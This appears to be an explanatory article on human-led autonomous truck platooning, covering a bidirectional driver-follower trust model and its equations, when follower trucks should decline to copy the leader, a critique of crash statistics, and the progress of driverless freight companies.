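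The lead driver should decide whether and when the convoy starts to overtake, because the driver can see the road ahead. Each follower's software should decide whether its own truck changes lanes, because its sensors have the best view of the space beside it. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) describes a platoon in which followers observe their surroundings and also obey commands from the lead vehicle. Those duties conflict in this example, and observation should take priority. The second truck should stay in its lane, slow down behind the tractor and report that it has done so.

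Responsibility should depend on what the driver could know and control. A driver who changes lanes despite a "truck 3 blocked" warning is responsible for splitting the convoy. If the display showed "clear" because a follower's sensors had missed a motorcycle, the driver could not have checked, and the company that built or operates the follower should be responsible for the result.

### Why would a driver trust the trucks behind?

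Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, set out a framework for trust in both directions. For the driver's trust in the followers, they adapt three grounds from research on trust within organisations:

- **Ability** is competence at the task. A follower shows it by braking smoothly, holding its lane and responding properly to traffic.
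- **Benevolence** is goodwill. The driver may perceive it when a follower keeps a safe distance and lets other vehicles merge.
- **Integrity** is keeping to rules and norms. A follower shows it by signalling, obeying speed limits and making its next action clear.

In the lane change, a follower shows ability by detecting the car and slowing smoothly. Leaving room for the car could look like benevolence, and reporting "staying in lane" would show integrity.

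Benevolence is the least convincing of the three, because a truck has no goodwill and the driver is judging spacing rules that engineers chose. The label may still be useful, since a competent follower can drive too close to other vehicles and lose the driver's confidence. But a driver who believes that the truck means well may expect it to make allowances it wasn't programmed to make.

Lead drivers will find it hard in practice to judge the followers' ability. Li and colleagues suggest measuring ability partly by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, but a lead driver would not feel jerky braking the way a passenger in the follower would. Lead drivers will therefore have to rely largely on mirrors and displays, and a display that shows only "maintaining distance" could make a badly driven truck seem well driven.

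### Can a truck trust its driver?

Li and colleagues also describe the followers' "trust" in the driver, by which they mean a calculated estimate of the driver's reliability, not a mental state. The estimate covers consistency (steady speed and smooth steering), rule compliance (signalling and speed limits), and context adaptability (adjusting sensibly to conditions, for example by slowing down in fog).

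The model links this reliability score, R, to the driver's trust in the follower, T. Both run from 0 to 1. With the settings that Li and colleagues use, the follower chooses its gap like this:

gap = minimum gap × [1 + 0.5 × (1 − R)]

The driver compares the gap with the one they expect, and forms a judgement, J:

J = 1 − 2 × [(gap − expected gap) ÷ expected gap]²

The model assumes that drivers who trust the follower more also drive better, so driving quality, Q, rises with trust:

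Q = 0.5 + 0.5 × T

At each step, trust and the reliability score move a fifth of the way towards the latest observations:

new T = 0.8 × T + 0.2 × J

new R = 0.8 × R + 0.2 × Q

In one of the paper's simulations, the trucks travel at about 100 km/h, where the minimum gap of one second is 27.8 metres. The driver then makes an error that cuts driving quality to 0.3 for half a second. The reliability score falls to about 0.3, so the gap becomes:

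27.8 × [1 + 0.5 × 0.7] = 37.5 metres

The driver expects a headway of 1.1 seconds on average, or 30.6 metres. A gap of 37.5 metres gives a judgement score of 0.90, so the driver's trust dips slightly. When the error ends, the gap, score and trust all recover.

Li and colleagues write that such an error can start a downward spiral in which a wider gap lowers the driver's trust, lower trust worsens the driving, and the gap widens again. Their own settings prevent this. Even if trust fell to zero, driving quality would be 0.5 and the gap would settle at 34.7 metres. A driver with average expectations would rate that gap at 0.96, which would raise trust again. They acknowledge that they simulated only a brief disturbance followed by recovery, and leave lasting low trust to future work.

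The simulation also leaves out the movement of the trucks. To add nearly 10 metres to the gap in half a second, the follower would have to average about 70 km/h slower than the leader. If it slowed gently, at 1 m/s², it would need more than four seconds, and the error would be over by then. No drivers took part, so it is unknown whether a lead driver would notice the extra 10 metres in a mirror or care about it. Li and colleagues accept that some drivers may become less vigilant as they relax, which would reverse the model's link between trust and driving quality.

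### What should the score change?

A follower's reliability score for the lead driver matters only if it changes what the follower does. Two followers that keep the same gap, give the same warnings and copy the same manoeuvres are equally safe, even if one scores its lead driver at 0.9 and the other at 0.4.

In the equations, the score changes only the gap, and even the lowest possible score extends the headway only from 1 second to 1.5. The longer headway helps if the lead driver brakes suddenly, but if the lead driver runs a red light, the follower still runs it, half a second later than it otherwise would. To prevent that, the software would have to warn the driver or stop following. Under the framework's design guidelines, the follower should prepare to intervene, but the equations have no rule for when it should intervene.

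A single score can also penalise good driving. A lead driver who swerves round a fallen ladder will seem inconsistent if the follower's sensors have not yet detected the ladder. Li and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest training the software on expert drivers. But the lead driver's main advantage is seeing hazards first, so the score could drop just when the driver is most useful. A drowsy driver, however, might hold a steady speed on a straight, empty road and score well until the first bend.

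### When should a follower refuse?

A follower's software should override the instruction to copy the leader if the manoeuvre would be unsafe for that truck at the moment it would carry it out. The lead driver's general score is a poor substitute for this check, because reliable drivers sometimes make serious mistakes.

Some real crashes involved driving that an automated follower clearly should not copy. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two trucks that ran stop signs in Alberta in late 2025 and an illegal U-turn that caused a head-on collision on Florida's Turnpike. If followers had copied the U-turn, each extra truck would have blocked the road for longer.

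If the leader speeds, the follower can respond more mildly, by holding the legal limit and letting the gap grow. If the leader brakes hard, a follower one second behind should brake at once, without waiting to work out whether the driver had a good reason. A swerve is harder to handle, because the leader may be crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen load, and a follower that refuses to cross could hit the load. If the follower's sensors can't tell which path is clear, it should brake.

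A follower that refuses also loses its guide and has to drive alone or stop. Lu and colleagues point out that a truck stopped on a motorway shoulder is itself a hazard. To refuse safely, a follower therefore needs many of the abilities of a truck that drives without a leader, which weakens one of the main attractions of following. The founder of Peloton, a platooning company that closed in 2021, told IEEE Spectrum that following another vehicle makes the technical challenges much simpler, but he still included watching for vehicles that cut in among them.

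### The argument for keeping a human in front

Lu and colleagues argue that human-led platoons are a practical step towards driverless freight. Professional drivers can interpret confusing roadworks and unusual behaviour that automation handles badly. In remote regions, where radio coverage is poor and help is far away, a driver in the lead truck can deal with problems. In winter, snow hides lane markings and interferes with sensors, but a driver can read clues such as the texture of the snow. The followers could gain experience in the platoon before driving alone, and the public might accept them more readily with a person in front.

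Their paper begins with an analysis of 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026. They attribute 31 (58.5%) mainly to the truck driver and 13 (24.5%) to other vehicles. Mechanical failures and bad weather each account for less than 10%.

These figures do not show that a human leader makes a platoon safer. Lu and colleagues chose the crashes from official investigations and news reports, which favour dramatic events. They did not compare the crashes with the miles trucks drove safely, or human-led platoons with other trucks. If anything, the figures are evidence against using a human leader, because a platoon keeps a human driver in the lead truck, where a mistake can affect all the others.

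Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Lu and colleagues attribute a rollover in British Columbia to illegal overtaking at excessive speed, but the headline of the news report they cite mentions brake failure. They also use a tunnel fire in Wyoming to illustrate truck drivers' poor judgement, although the fire began when a pickup lost control. There are only 53 crashes, so moving a few between categories would noticeably change the percentages.

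The argument about winter is stronger, since a leader who slows for ice gives the followers an early warning. But the leader cannot stop a follower's trailer from jackknifing. Minn-Dak, a sugar-beet cooperative in North Dakota and Minnesota, has tested a platoon with one human-driven truck and one follower. According to Metzger's *Autonomous Sugarbeet Hauling*, its trucks are "manned" in bad weather, presumably with a person driving each one. So this platoon does not yet use its human leader in the conditions where Lu and colleagues expect one to help most.

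Removing the safety rider from the follower has not gone as planned either. The 2022 *MDFC Deployment Overview* from Kratos, which supplied the automation, proposed six months with a safety rider in the follower and then, if the state agreed, six months without one. Metzger's later proposal, made after more than 100,000 miles of driving, still keeps a rider behind the follower's wheel at all times. In June 2026, a Kratos platoon carried racing equipment more than 2,500 miles across the United States, again with a safety operator in the follower, according to CDLLife's *Platooning autonomous trucks haul ‘critical race equipment’ for NASCAR on 2,500-mile trek*.

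China has gone further by permitting Pony.ai to test followers with nobody in the driver's seat on a motorway in the Beijing region, according to Gabriella (2025) in *Pony.ai approved for autonomous truck platooning test with empty driver's seat*. *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* gives the company's projection that one driver leading four such trucks would cut freight costs per kilometre by 29% and raise profit by 195%. The two figures are consistent if a fleet starts with a profit margin of about 13%, but they are projections from trials, not results from normal business.

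### Trucks with no leader

Lu and colleagues' claim that human involvement is "not merely preferable but necessary" for the foreseeable future is already out of date on some routes. They themselves report that the American company Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025 with nobody on board. According to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026), Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, and a large carrier has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system.

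Other companies are working without a lead truck. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reports that two electric trucks with no cabs now carry freight every day between warehouses in Marysville, Ohio. Kodiak, another American developer, said in September that its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the on-board observer taking control, and that it would remove the observer by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). On 1 December it was still approaching its driverless motorway debut (Fisher, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026).

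Trucks without a leader also have commercial advantages. A freight company does not have to gather five loads for the same route at the same time, and the trucks do not have to stop when a lead driver reaches the legal limit on working hours. Trans.info reports that Daimler Truck and others turned towards self-driving trucks after platooning trials in Europe saved less fuel than expected and the trucks struggled to hold a stable convoy in traffic.

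The safety evidence for driverless trucks is still limited. Even if Aurora had no serious crash in its 440,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one every 147,000 miles, at 95% confidence. Much of the driving has also been on Texas motorways, where snow is rare. Public acceptance remains an obstacle too. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Teamsters union sued over California's new rules when the state began to permit tests of heavy automated trucks in 2026.

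Driverless freight therefore doesn't have to start with human-led platoons everywhere, but a human leader may still be useful on remote or snowy roads where no company has shown that its trucks can manage alone. A freight company could test this by running human-led platoons and single automated trucks on the same northern route for a winter, with a safety driver in every automated truck, and counting how often those drivers had to intervene.
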